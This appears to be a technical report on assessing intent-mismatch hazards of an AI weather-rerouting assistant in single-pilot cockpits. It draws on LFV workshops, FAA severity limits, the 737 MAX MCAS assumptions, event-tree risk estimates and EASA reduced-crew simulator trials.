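Meyer and colleagues call the hazard in their method a "discrepancy of expectation", a significant difference between what the operator expects and what the automation does. For an assistant that acts, this is an intent mismatch. Their term also covers systems that only display information, such as the flight tracker that misled Malaysia Airlines about MH370.

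The surprise comes later, if at all, and Meyer and colleagues treat it as part of the defence against an accident. They use James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when a danger passes through holes in several layers of protection. A surprised pilot has at least noticed the mismatch and can start to correct it. A design that only reduced surprises could therefore make flying more dangerous if pilots stayed mistaken for longer.

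Each discrepancy has three attributes: origin, detection and containment.

A discrepancy's origin is functional if the automation departs from its specification, for instance because of a software bug. It is non-functional if the automation works as specified and the operator's expectation is wrong. The workshop covers only non-functional discrepancies because engineers already have mature methods for technical failures. The distinction is harder to apply to a learned assistant because its specification may not settle which way to go around a particular storm.

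Detection describes who notices the discrepancy. The operator may notice it, someone else may, or it may go unnoticed for years until conditions make it dangerous. As an example of detection by someone else, Meyer and colleagues give a second pilot who finds a mistake in the flight computer's settings that the first pilot missed. The experts they interviewed also pointed out that a captain and a first officer can surprise each other much as automation surprises pilots. Flying alone would remove those misunderstandings, but also the second pilot's checks.

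Containment describes how far the effects spread before someone corrects them. In the mildest case, the operator only has to revise an expectation. In the next case, the operator has made wrong entries but can correct them at the workstation. In a "breakout", the aircraft's path or speed has already changed and someone has to restore the safety margin. The rerouting assistant can turn the aircraft after 30 seconds of silence, so many of its mismatches would probably end in a breakout.

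### Four steps

Meyer and colleagues express the non-functional case as a formula:

Non-functional discrepancy = critical cue + corruption mode

A cue is a piece of information that an operator uses to make a decision, and it is critical if the decision affects safety. A corruption mode is a way the cue can go wrong, such as arriving too late, being too small, or looking too similar to something else. The plus sign only means that the team pairs a cue with a corruption mode. An accurate cue can still count as corrupted if the operator misreads it, never looks at it, or relies on it after it is out of date.

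The workshop has four steps:

1. **List the automated functions.** Participants work from the indicators they can see or hear, such as a speed display or a collision warning.
2. **List the critical cues for each function.** These include the cues that people use to plan, time and monitor an action, and to recover when something goes wrong. Participants may need to split a broad cue. "Flight level", for example, could mean the level an aircraft has reached, requested or received clearance for.
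3. **Assign a corruption mode to each cue.** The team explains why the operator would fail to check the cue or would misunderstand it.
4. **Write the hazard.** The team describes the situation, what the operator expects, and how the corrupted cue left that expectation wrong.

The team then assesses the consequences in the usual way.

Meyer and colleagues use the Asiana accident to illustrate the third step. The cue was the autothrottle mode display, which they suggest was "too small" or unclear. But the crew also misunderstood the mode itself, so a team that stopped at "too small" might enlarge the word HOLD without correcting the misunderstanding. Trying several corruption modes on each cue is safer, including "too poor" for a cue that leaves out something the pilot needs to know.

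### Expectation hazards of the rerouting assistant

The table applies the four steps to the first draft of the weather-rerouting assistant. All the details are invented. The last column shows whether the second pilot in a normal crew, with both pilots awake at the controls, could have been the outside detector.

| No. | Function | Critical cue | Corruption mode | Hazard | Second pilot as outside detector? |
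|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a route | Storm picture on the assistant's map | Too old: a 12-minute-old picture looks like a live one | The pilot expects the route to avoid the storm, but it uses a gap that is closing. | **Yes**, by comparing the map with the radar |
| 2 | Start the turn | Countdown beside the route | Too silent | The pilot is on the radio and expects the assistant to wait for an answer, but the aircraft turns. | **Yes**, by watching the map while the first pilot talks |
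| 3 | Change the route | Line on the map | Too similar: the old and new lines look alike | The pilot expects to pass north of the storm, but the assistant has switched to the south. | **Yes**, after hearing the first pilot accept the northern route |
| 4 | Return to the original route | Banking of the aircraft | Too late: there is no earlier sign | The pilot expects to stay on the detour until told otherwise, but the aircraft turns back. | **No**, because neither pilot gets a warning |
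| 5 | Resume after a manual heading | Heading mode on the autopilot display | Too poor: it doesn't show that the assistant will resume | The pilot expects to keep the selected heading, but the assistant steers back to its own route. | **Probably not**, if both pilots had the same training |
| 6 | Forecast the fuel | Fuel expected at the destination | Too late: the figure still assumes the original route | The pilot expects to land with the full reserve, but the detour will use part of it. | **Yes**, by calculating the fuel separately |
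| 7 | Show the route to a pilot who has just woken | Line on the map | Too poor: it doesn't show who chose the route | The woken pilot expects that a colleague approved the route, but the assistant changed it alone. | **Not applicable**, because both pilots are awake in a normal crew |

A second pilot might catch hazards 1, 2, 3 and 6. For a flight with one pilot at the controls, the team would have to show what else could catch them. Hazards 4 and 5 would be dangerous even in today's cockpit, so the designers should improve the cues regardless of crew size. Hazard 7 arises only because one pilot sleeps during the cruise.

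The team should describe each hazard in more detail than fits in the table. For hazard 6, they might write: "The pilot has accepted a detour and is deciding whether there is enough fuel for a second one. The display still shows the fuel expected on the original route. Nothing marks the figure as out of date, so the pilot expects to land with the full reserve." From this description, designers can see which cue to change, and testers can recreate the situation.

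### Three trials in air traffic control

LFV tried the method on three systems with very different amounts of automation. Two people with controller experience took part in each trial, sometimes with other specialists.

The first system was an AI assistant that recommends ways to keep aircraft apart en route and leaves the controller to carry them out. One of the two controllers at the December 2022 workshop had already used such an assistant in simulated traffic. The method worked well, though participants found it hard to think of the cues that mattered to their decisions.

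In October 2023, the team examined a remote tower from which one controller would serve two airports at once, using video, radar and electronic flight strips. This automation only gathers and presents information. The controllers found the method difficult because they struggled to describe what they expected, and even to identify which parts of their equipment counted as automation.

The third system, the Digital Tower Assistant (DITA), can guide an arriving flight from the edge of the approach area to the runway in simple traffic. It issues the clearances itself, including the clearance to land. The December 2023 workshop brought together two people who had controlled traffic with DITA in an earlier experiment, two design experts and a human factors expert. They found many hazards in one day, and Meyer and colleagues believe the group would have found more with more time.

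The least automated system was the hardest to analyse, which Meyer and colleagues attribute mainly to familiarity. The controllers had worked with most of the remote tower's equipment for years, though for only one airport at a time, and were no longer aware of what they expected from it. They might have found the exercise easier just before the equipment entered service. Another possible explanation is that people don't think of a display as automation, which makes their expectations of it harder to identify. The trials can't separate the two explanations, because the remote tower was both the most familiar system and the least automated. The DITA group also had designers in the room and had just seen the system demonstrated, which may have helped.

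Familiarity could cause the same difficulty in a cockpit. Pilots in extended minimum-crew operations would use many displays they already know, but without a colleague reading them too. A workshop that considered only the new assistant could miss pilots' old expectations, such as expecting someone else to listen to the radio while they work out the fuel.

An assessor can bring out such habits by asking people about their work before asking about the machine. Woltjer, Stefansson and Bjursten Carlsson (2024), in *Resilience and new technology*, did this for an early AI tool that would give pilots flight information. They asked pilots and controllers what good service looks like today, and learned that controllers partly improvise, adapting what they tell each pilot to the situation. An assessor could ask airline pilots what a good colleague does when a detour gets longer. If they say that a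 good colleague speaks up before changing the plan, the assessor has found an expectation that the assistant may not meet.

The trials are only weak evidence that the method would work for a cockpit assistant. They involved very few people and no airline operation. DITA follows fixed rules, and the one AI system only gave advice, so none of the trials covered a learned system that can act by itself. Safety experts led the workshops, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method took considerable knowledge and skill. They also report no comparison with a conventional workshop, which might have found many of the same hazards.

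### Running the workshop

The method builds on EUROCONTROL's guidance, which recommends a group of four to six people. The group needs an active pilot and an active controller, a moderator, a note-taker, a safety analyst and someone who knows the operation well, though one person can fill two of these roles. The pilot and controller must not have helped develop the operation, since people tend to be poor critics of their own designs. Their superiors should not attend.

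For the rerouting assistant, the team might invite a pilot who often flies long routes at night and a controller who handles requests to avoid storms. Later sessions could include different pilots and a dispatcher.

Participants should name as many hazards as they can, and nobody may criticise or analyse a hazard during the session. The *Guidance Material* suggests four half-hour rounds in a single morning, with short breaks between them. A larger group isn't necessarily more productive, because people stop thinking of hazards while they listen to someone else. If many people have to attend, they can work in pairs or write down their own ideas first.

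Participants can prepare by trying the assistant in a simulator or mock-up. The team can also record the session and play it back while the pilots describe what they noticed and expected, a technique called retrospective think-aloud. The DITA participants said the demonstration refreshed their memory of the system. The remote tower controllers thought video could help, but only if it showed the scene from their viewpoint.

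A team could also pause the recording just before the assistant acts and ask each pilot to write down what the assistant will do next. This step isn't in LFV's guideline, but it would record the pilots' expectations before a designer could influence them. A wrong prediction would be good evidence that a mismatch is possible.

Demonstrations have their own bias. EUROCONTROL prefers morning sessions because people are fresher then, but the pilot in the rerouting example is alone at night. Rested participants who know they are looking for problems may overestimate how easily that pilot would notice a small or silent cue.

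The results depend heavily on what the participants can imagine, so the moderator needs a way to judge them. Before the workshop, the moderator prepares a private list of hazards, sorted into categories. Meyer and colleagues' earlier review could supply some of the categories, since it lists 13 factors that contribute to automation surprise, including silent mode changes, contradictory feedback, fatigue and poor training. During the session, the moderator can mention a neglected category but should avoid suggesting specific hazards. Afterward, the *Guidance Material* treats these as signs of a poor workshop:

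- None of the hazards surprised the moderator or the safety analyst.
- Far fewer than half of the hazards involve people.
- Some of the prepared categories have few or no hazards.
- The participants did not find most of the hazards on the private list.

Any of these may justify another session. Finding no surprises is less worrying if the operation differs only slightly from one a team has already analysed thoroughly.

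### Combining the workshop with STPA

An STPA team would find the assistant's switch to the southern route by asking when a change of route would be unsafe, while workshop participants would find it by asking what the line on the map leads the pilot to expect.

The workshop is more likely than STPA to find problems that don't begin with a command. In hazard 7, the woken pilot misunderstands a route that is already on the map. An STPA analyst could find this while tracing the feedback to the resting pilot, but only after identifying an unsafe action that the misunderstanding might explain. STPA is better at covering people who aren't in the room, because its diagram includes every controller. If only pilots attend the workshop, they could easily forget the air traffic controller, and the workshop can't identify a hazard from a cue that nobody mentions.

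Each method can improve the other. The STPA team can check its explanations against the pilots' predictions, and the moderator can take part of the private list from the table of unsafe control actions. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes a related combination for the HAIKU project's rerouting and diversion assistant. The researchers used STPA to look for hazardous scenarios while pilots tried out different divisions of work in simulations. The project was only partly complete at that point, and the paper gives no results from the hazard analysis.

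EUROCONTROL recommends brainstorming before any analysis of functions and failures, because people who have just worked through a list of failures tend to keep thinking of more failures. STPA could narrow people's thinking in a similar way, so the pilots in the workshop should not see the control diagram or the table of unsafe actions beforehand.

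## Rating severity and likelihood when nothing has failed

Once a team has listed the hazards, it has to rate the severity and likelihood of each one. Test and service records of similar parts usually help engineers estimate how often aircraft equipment will fail, but no such records exist for intent mismatches.

### Severity classes and probability targets

The FAA's August 2024 guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failure conditions by their effects and limits how often each class may occur.

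| Class | Typical effects | Limit per flight hour, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
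| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

Manufacturers don't have to prove the figure for minor conditions by calculation. For catastrophic conditions, they must also show that no single failure could cause them.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each one flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. Across the fleet, a condition at the catastrophic limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening, while a condition at the major limit would happen about 900 times.

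### Why a mismatch doesn't fit

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended. Mistakes by pilots or developers are errors, which may cause failures but aren't failures themselves.

A failure condition can result from a failure or an error, so a team could bring a mismatch into the process by treating the rule behind it as an error in the requirements. For example, it could treat the rerouting assistant's rule that 30 seconds of silence means consent this way. But the team would still have no failure rate, because manufacturers address requirements errors through development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors that doesn't produce a probability per hour.

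Severity is also hard to rate. The FAA gives routine flight plan changes as an example of a minor increase in workload. If the assistant switches to the southern route and the pilot notices and cancels the change, the effect is about that small. If the pilot doesn't notice and the new route crosses the path of another aircraft, the effect could be catastrophic. The team therefore can't choose a severity class without making an assumption about whether the pilot will notice.

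Manufacturers may make such assumptions, but they have to justify them by verifying that the aircraft gives the pilot the necessary indication, that the pilot will recognise it, and that the pilot can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists review the case, and complex situations may need simulator or flight tests. If the assumption is justified, the manufacturer may treat the pilot's action as done. Otherwise, it has to change the task or the system. A manufacturer can't claim that the pilot will succeed nine times in ten, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors.

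An intent mismatch often fails the first of these checks. The map can display the new route, but no warning light comes on when the pilot still thinks the old one is in effect.

### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down if a single sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

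Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as a major hazard in normal flight, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. It assumed that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column or the dropping nose, and would correct the trim immediately. It also assumed that if the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

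Pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator. Engineers moved the tail as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. The pilots therefore faced only one problem, with fairly clear symptoms. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the assessment and kept the rating.

In service, a faulty sensor caused warnings and conflicting readings as well as triggering MCAS. As Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and it did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered almost all of these movements but only partly countered the last few, and all 189 people aboard died.

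The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced similar alerts on 10 March 2019, before a crash that killed all 157 people aboard. They discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS moved the tail again.

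Another Lion Air crew had survived the same fault in the first aircraft on its previous flight. They switched off the electric trim only after several nose-down movements, then switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, but they show that Boeing could not treat an immediate, correct response as certain.

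Unlike the mismatch over the southern route, these accidents began with a broken sensor, but in both cases the severity rating depends on what the pilot does. If Boeing had assumed that the crew might not respond correctly, it would have had to consider a catastrophic rating. That rating would have made the probability limit 10,000 times lower and required a design in which one faulty sensor could not cause the condition.

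### What the NTSB recommended and what changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The board wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded control movement, taking into account all the alerts the crew might face at once. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and add those methods to its guidance. The other recommendations were for cockpit tools that would help pilots see which action was most urgent.

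Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, it required the FAA to review and update its requirements on cockpit human factors. Another provision, *Flight crew alerting* in the U.S. Code, has generally barred the FAA since 27 December 2022 from certifying new large airliners without a crew alerting system.

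Another provision, more relevant to mismatches, requires the manufacturer to show that it made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions before the FAA can approve a new or amended design. But according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, this requirement starts only after the FAA has issued certain regulations.

In its 2024 guidance, the FAA includes the three checks on crew response described above and tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the pilot does the wrong thing or nothing. The revision draws on working-group recommendations from 2010, so the accidents were not the only reason for it. The guidance still has a weakness, because manufacturers can assume the crew will respond correctly once specialists agree that an indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Specialists who had seen only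 Boeing's simulator test might well have agreed to both.

Airlines need to know these assumptions too, because they train the pilots. A committee advised the FAA and industry to share the assumptions with operators and use the operators' feedback to check the safety assessment. In its response, the FAA (2022) committed to evaluating its existing rules, policy and standards on the human-machine interface.

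### An event tree for the rerouting assistant

An event tree begins with an event and follows what could happen next, with a probability for each branch. The tree below follows the worst branch for the weather-rerouting assistant. All its inputs are invented.

1. The assistant reroutes the aircraft 0.1 times per flight hour, or once every ten hours.
2. In 1 of every 100 reroutes, the assistant's intent differs from what the pilot expects.
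3. Of those mismatches, 1 in 100 would endanger the aircraft if nobody corrected it.
4. The pilot misses 1 in 10 of the dangerous mismatches.

Multiplying the four gives the rate of dangerous mismatches that nobody corrects:

0.1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶

That is one in a million per flight hour with a lone pilot. The last input has to describe only dangerous mismatches, because a pilot might notice 90% of all mismatches but a much smaller share of the dangerous ones, for instance if those tend to happen when the radio is busy.

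Suppose a second pilot is awake at the controls and also misses 1 in 10 mismatches when working independently. The benefit of adding this pilot depends on how often both pilots miss the same mismatch, which can be roughly estimated with the dependence formulas from nuclear safety.

| Second pilot | Chance of also missing it | Uncorrected, per million hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1 | None |
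| Independent | 10% | 0.10 | 10-fold |
| Moderately dependent | 23% | 0.23 | 4.4-fold |
| Highly dependent | 55% | 0.55 | 1.8-fold |

If the team rates the outcome as hazardous, it can compare the likelihood with the limit of 0.1 per million hours, although the FAA wrote that limit for failure conditions. The lone pilot's figure is ten times that limit, and an independent second pilot would bring it down to exactly the limit. The FAA says that a factor of three could still count as "on the order of" the limit, so moderate dependence between the pilots might also pass, but high dependence would not. The same two pilots could therefore pass or fail depending on a judgment about how similar their mistakes are.

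### Which input matters most

The tree multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The important difference between the inputs is how uncertain each one is. The next table varies each input over a range while keeping the others at their original values. These ranges are also invented, except for the upper end of the last one.

| Input | Original value | Plausible range | Uncorrected, per million hours |
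|---|---|---|---|
| Reroutes per flight hour | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Share that are mismatched | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 to 1 in 30 | 0.33 to 3.3 |
| Share dangerous if uncorrected | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 to 1 in 30 | 0.33 to 3.3 |
| Share the pilot misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to 9 in 16 | 0.1 to 5.6 |

The pilot's miss rate contributes the most uncertainty here, because the high end of its range is 56 times the low end. The range for reroutes is narrow because an airline can count them in its flight records, but it has much less information about what its pilots fail to notice.

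The figure of 9 in 16 comes from a simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues, which *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024) reviews for the FAA. The autopilot unexpectedly levelled off during a descent, and only 7 of the 16 pilots correctly assessed the situation and reduced the speed, taking 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added cues about the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded correctly. The participants came from a French aerospace school, and some had only 15 hours' experience with automated functions, so airline pilots would probably miss the problem less often. But the experiment shows that a miss rate above one half is possible, and that the rate depends on the display as well as the pilot.

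The result ranges from about 0.006 per million hours, with every input at its best value, to 125 per million hours, with every input at its worst. The highest estimate is more than 20,000 times the lowest, so a team that reported only "one in a million" would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

### When the data are missing

Experiments can narrow some of these ranges, but a team often has to make an early decision before running any. It could ask pilots, controllers and designers for a low, a likely and a high value for each input, with reasons. They should answer separately before discussing their estimates, so that they don't just adopt the most senior person's figures. The team then uses the whole range in the calculation.

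Bounding cases sometimes settle the matter with less argument. If the design is acceptable with every input at its worst plausible value, the exact values don't matter. If the team rates the outcome as catastrophic, even the best case above, 6 per billion hours, is well over the limit of 1 per billion, so the team should change the design before spending months refining the estimates.

The team can also rate severity without assuming that the pilot will catch the problem. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) wrote a similar method, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), after the 737 MAX accidents. Analysts first rate the effects of an error, such as failing to cancel a route into a storm, as if nothing would prevent or correct it. They then list the safeguards and rate the effects again. In normal conditions, a result of major or less is acceptable. For anything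 worse, the designers need more safeguards. They may argue that the error is too unlikely to expect in service only after they run out of practicable safeguards.

A large drop between the two ratings shows which safeguards need the most evidence. GAMA counts a check by the other pilot as a safeguard, so an analysis that lowered an error's rating from catastrophic to major in a two-pilot cockpit may not hold for a pilot flying alone. The first rating is too harsh to use as the final one, though, because many ordinary functions would be rated catastrophic if no pilot ever corrected anything.

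For a proposal to reduce the crew, it is often most useful to compare the risk with the two-pilot baseline. The first three inputs in the tree are the same with one pilot or two, so they cancel out of the ratio. With moderate dependence, removing the second pilot raises the risk 4.4-fold, however often the assistant reroutes the aircraft. This ratio is still uncertain, but estimating it requires far fewer inputs than estimating the absolute rate.

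The inputs cancel only if nothing else changes. A lone pilot has more to do and might miss 2 in 10 instead of 1 in 10, which would make the increase nearly ninefold. Today's two pilots also plan routes around storms without this assistant, so the team has to count the bad routes they choose as well as the mismatches they avoid.

Roelen designed the EASA study's framework for this kind of comparison. It applies the same severity classes to the outcome of a sequence of events whether or not the sequence began with a failure. One of its scenarios, for example, is hazardous weather on the flight path. A team could therefore use the framework to rate an intent mismatch. However, the study later switched to qualitative ratings, which shows how hard the probabilities are to estimate.

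### Whether to put numbers on human error

The FAA has good reasons for its reluctance. Cardosi and colleagues found no valid method for reliably predicting what pilots will do in actual operations. Even response times, which are easy to measure, vary greatly with the situation. Older simulator studies suggest allowing 8 to 11 seconds for an urgent alert. In a test of a collision-warning system, pilots who had been watching a warning about the other aircraft for 40 seconds responded to the command in under 2 seconds. Accident investigators allowed the crew that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 35 seconds to recognise the bird strike, understand the loss of thrust and choose a course of action. Cardosi and colleagues also warn that simulator results are a best case.

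Another objection is that an event tree includes only the ways a pilot can fail to stop a known hazard. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. They found that pilots adapt procedures that don't quite fit and solve problems nobody foresaw. Pilots also cope with smaller variations every day, which accident records don't capture. An event tree has no branch for a pilot who notices something the analysis left out, so it will tend to undervalue pilots, including the second one.

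On the other hand, leaving out the miss rate still means assuming one. A manufacturer that assumes the pilot will respond has in effect set the rate to zero, which is less believable than 1 in 10. The 1% rule in aviation medicine already relies on such a number. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods for assessing pilots' responses probably existed but that manufacturers weren't routinely using them. Five years later, GAMA still told analysts to assume that no validated method could reliably predict the probability of a crew error.

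The numbers are most useful for comparing designs and deciding what to study next. In the example, they show that the team should investigate what pilots miss before it refines its count of reroutes. They are much weaker evidence that an operation meets an absolute limit, especially one as low as one in a billion. A team that uses them should state the range and explain how it made each estimate, so a reviewer can change an input and see whether the decision changes.

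### Common mistakes

A low average can hide a dangerous situation. The FAA's limits are averages over all the flight hours of an aircraft type, most of which are uneventful. Suppose all the reroutes in the example happen during the one hour in 20 that an aircraft spends near storms. The risk in those hours is then 20 per million, compared with the average of one per million. It will be higher still if the pilot is also tired, because the miss rate of 1 in 10 is an average too, and a tired pilot would miss more. The team should calculate the risk separately for the hardest conditions it intends to allow, such as a lone pilot near storms at night.

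The team can also easily count one safeguard twice. The experts who estimated that only 1 mismatch in 100 is dangerous may have assumed that the pilot would see any storm on the radar and steer around it. If so, the same pilot and radar are counted again in the last step of the tree. If 1 mismatch in 10 would be dangerous without the pilot, the real result is ten times higher, at one in 100,000 per hour. To avoid this, the team can write down what each estimate assumes about the pilot, the displays and the other safeguards.

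Finally, a team may mistake the assistant's accuracy for the safety of the assistant and pilot together. An accuracy test would count the southern route as correct, whatever the pilot expected. Better accuracy can also make pilots check less carefully. Suppose an update halves the number of dangerous mismatches, but pilots come to trust the assistant and miss 3 in 10 of them instead of 1 in 10. The risk would then be 50% higher than before the update.

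## Testing the pilot and the assistant together

The least certain input in the event tree for the rerouting assistant was the share of dangerous mismatches that the pilot misses. To measure it, engineers have to put pilots and the assistant in a simulator together, create mismatches, and record what the pilots do.

### Designing the trial

An equivalent level of safety is judged against today's crews, so the trial should include them. For the rerouting assistant, three groups could fly the same stormy night route: two pilots without the assistant, two pilots with it, and one pilot with it. Approval depends mainly on how the lone pilots compare with the crews without the assistant. The two-pilot crews with the assistant help explain any difference by separating the effect of the software from the effect of removing the second pilot.

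Crews without the assistant can't misunderstand it, so the team also needs measures that apply to every group, such as how close the aircraft comes to a storm and how much fuel it has left.

The team can draw the mismatches from its STPA and workshop. For the switch to the southern route, the simulator operator sends new weather data while the pilot is talking to a controller, and the assistant changes route as its designers intended. Making the assistant fly into a storm would be a poor substitute because it would test the pilots' response to a malfunction instead of a mismatch. The operator should also reproduce the radio calls and alerts that would accompany the event in service, which Boeing's simulator test of MCAS did not do.

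The team needs evidence that pilots expect the northern route at that moment. Asking the participants what they expect would put them on guard, so the team should ask other pilots, such as those in the workshop.

Participants shouldn't know what the team is looking for. The team might describe the trial as a study of workload at night, include flights on which nothing unusual happens, and explain the real purpose afterward. The uneventful flights also show how often pilots overrule the assistant when nothing is wrong. Each pilot should face a particular mismatch only once, because a pilot who has been misled by it will watch for it next time.

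At least one flight should present a problem that no checklist covers. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction.

The table shows what the team could measure, with invented results for one lone pilot.

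| Measure | How to record it | Result after the switch to the southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | First remark, look at the changed route, or relevant action | The pilot questions the turn after 50 seconds. |
| Correct intervention | Comparison with answers agreed before the trial | The pilot restores the northern route. |
| Workload | Ratings, plus missed calls and unfinished tasks | The pilot misses one of four radio calls. |
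| Remaining safety margin | Simulator data on position, traffic and fuel | The aircraft stays 26 nautical miles from the storm. |

An average detection time can leave out the worst results. If eight pilots notice the switch after 30 seconds and two never notice it, the average is 30 seconds because it covers only the eight who noticed. The team should report the share of pilots who never noticed alongside the detection times.

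It should also publish its measures and pass criteria before the first flight, so that nobody can later choose a measure that makes the results look good. *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan* (Rutten and Buch, 2023) described the tests in EASA's experiments on smaller crews 20 months before the larger one took place.

### The A350 trial

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes that larger experiment, which took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two scenarios under extended minimum-crew operations. Most crews paired a captain with a first officer, and only three pairs worked for the same airline. The captain always took the rest period, so the other pilot had to decide when to call for help.

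Nobody slept during the rest period. A researcher took the captain to a briefing room or coffee bar and brought them back two or three minutes after the call. To imitate the grogginess of waking up, the captain was supposed to only observe and be briefed until 15 minutes after the call. The pilots knew beforehand that something would cut the rest period short, so they were probably more alert than on an ordinary night.

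On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported that a passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then stable, and finally in urgent need of a hospital. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. Four of the lone pilots called the captain after the first or second report, and five waited for the last one. Some later said they would have waited longer in real life, because waking the captain could disrupt the rest of the flight.

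One of the pilots who waited chose Lisbon after overlooking the notice that it was closed. The pilot noticed the mistake at least five minutes later, while explaining the situation to the captain, and the crew went to Faro instead, which added only a few minutes to the flight. The captain's return led the pilot to find the error, even though the captain brought no new information. An assistant that accepted the pilot's choice and planned a route to Lisbon would not have prompted the same explanation.

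A returning captain could also make the mistake. In another crew, the captain came back early, overlooked the notice about Lisbon and chose to go there, though the crew eventually settled on Rabat.

The other scenario was a flight from Munich to San Francisco. One hydraulic system overheated ten minutes after the captain left, and a second began losing fluid when the captain sat down again. Every lone pilot called the captain within a few minutes of the first failure and carried out the checklists correctly, but one accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because that set off another warning.

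The lone pilots rated their mental workload on a scale from 0 to 10. The median was 3.0 in the medical emergency and 7.9 in the hydraulic failure, where two pilots gave the maximum and two gave zero. These ratings may understate the work of flying alone, because in 11 of the 18 flights the captain began helping before the 15 minutes were up, often by calculating landing distances or joining in the decision.

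In eight flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was allowed to take part, and in four of those the crew later changed it. This suggests that a second opinion often matters, but a changed decision isn't always better. Two of the four changes sent an aircraft with failed hydraulics to London, about an hour farther away. Those crews had calculated that they needed a very long runway because they left out the thrust reversers, which still worked. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the crews did this by mistake or to keep an extra margin.

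No normal two-pilot crew flew either scenario, so nobody can tell how many of these problems came from flying alone. Two pilots who had been together throughout might also have overlooked the notice about Lisbon or left out the reversers. Rutten and colleagues use the trial to identify possible hazards and make no claim about how often they would occur.

### What pilots' ratings leave out

The A350 pilots also rated their awareness of the situation. In the medical emergency, captains who had just returned had a median score of 49.6, compared with 39.0 for the pilots who had been at the controls all along. In the hydraulic failure, the scores were 46.9 and 32.8.

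Rutten and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly. That may be true, but the scoring method favours anyone with little to do:

Awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how complicated and changeable the situation seems, and supply is how much attention the pilot can give it. Suppose two pilots each rate their understanding at 7 and their supply at 6. If the busy pilot rates demand at 8 and the observing pilot rates it at 3, the busy pilot scores 5 and the observer scores 10, even though both rate their understanding the same.

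Pilots' ratings of their own performance have a similar weakness. The returning captain who first chose Lisbon later gave themselves 10 out of 10. But the lone pilot who chose Lisbon had the lowest awareness score of the nine lone pilots, so self-ratings can point to a real problem.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction are even harder to use as evidence of safety. A pilot who never notices that the assistant has changed the route has no reason to rate the assistant lower. High trust may also lead the pilot to check less. Designers still need these ratings, because pilots may switch off an assistant they dislike, but they can't replace a count of what pilots missed.

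EASA used a better approach in an earlier project on training pilots to handle startle. Forty pilots took the training and then flew test scenarios, and researchers scored their performance against a list of observable behaviours.

### The A320 trial

The smaller of EASA's two experiments on extended minimum-crew operations looked at sleep, fatigue and boredom. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) report in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* that they hoped to have ten crews fly twice, once with an interrupted rest period and once without. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, who flew once each. The A350 pilots received €500, but the A320 pilots received only their expenses and had to arrive at 3 a.m.

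The pilots had slept about three and a half hours when they reached the simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. They began a simulated flight to Cape Verde at 6 a.m., and half an hour later the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat. Electrodes on the first officer's face recorded brain activity and eye movements. The researchers had not told the pilots that the rest period might end early or that the trial was about grogginess after sleep.

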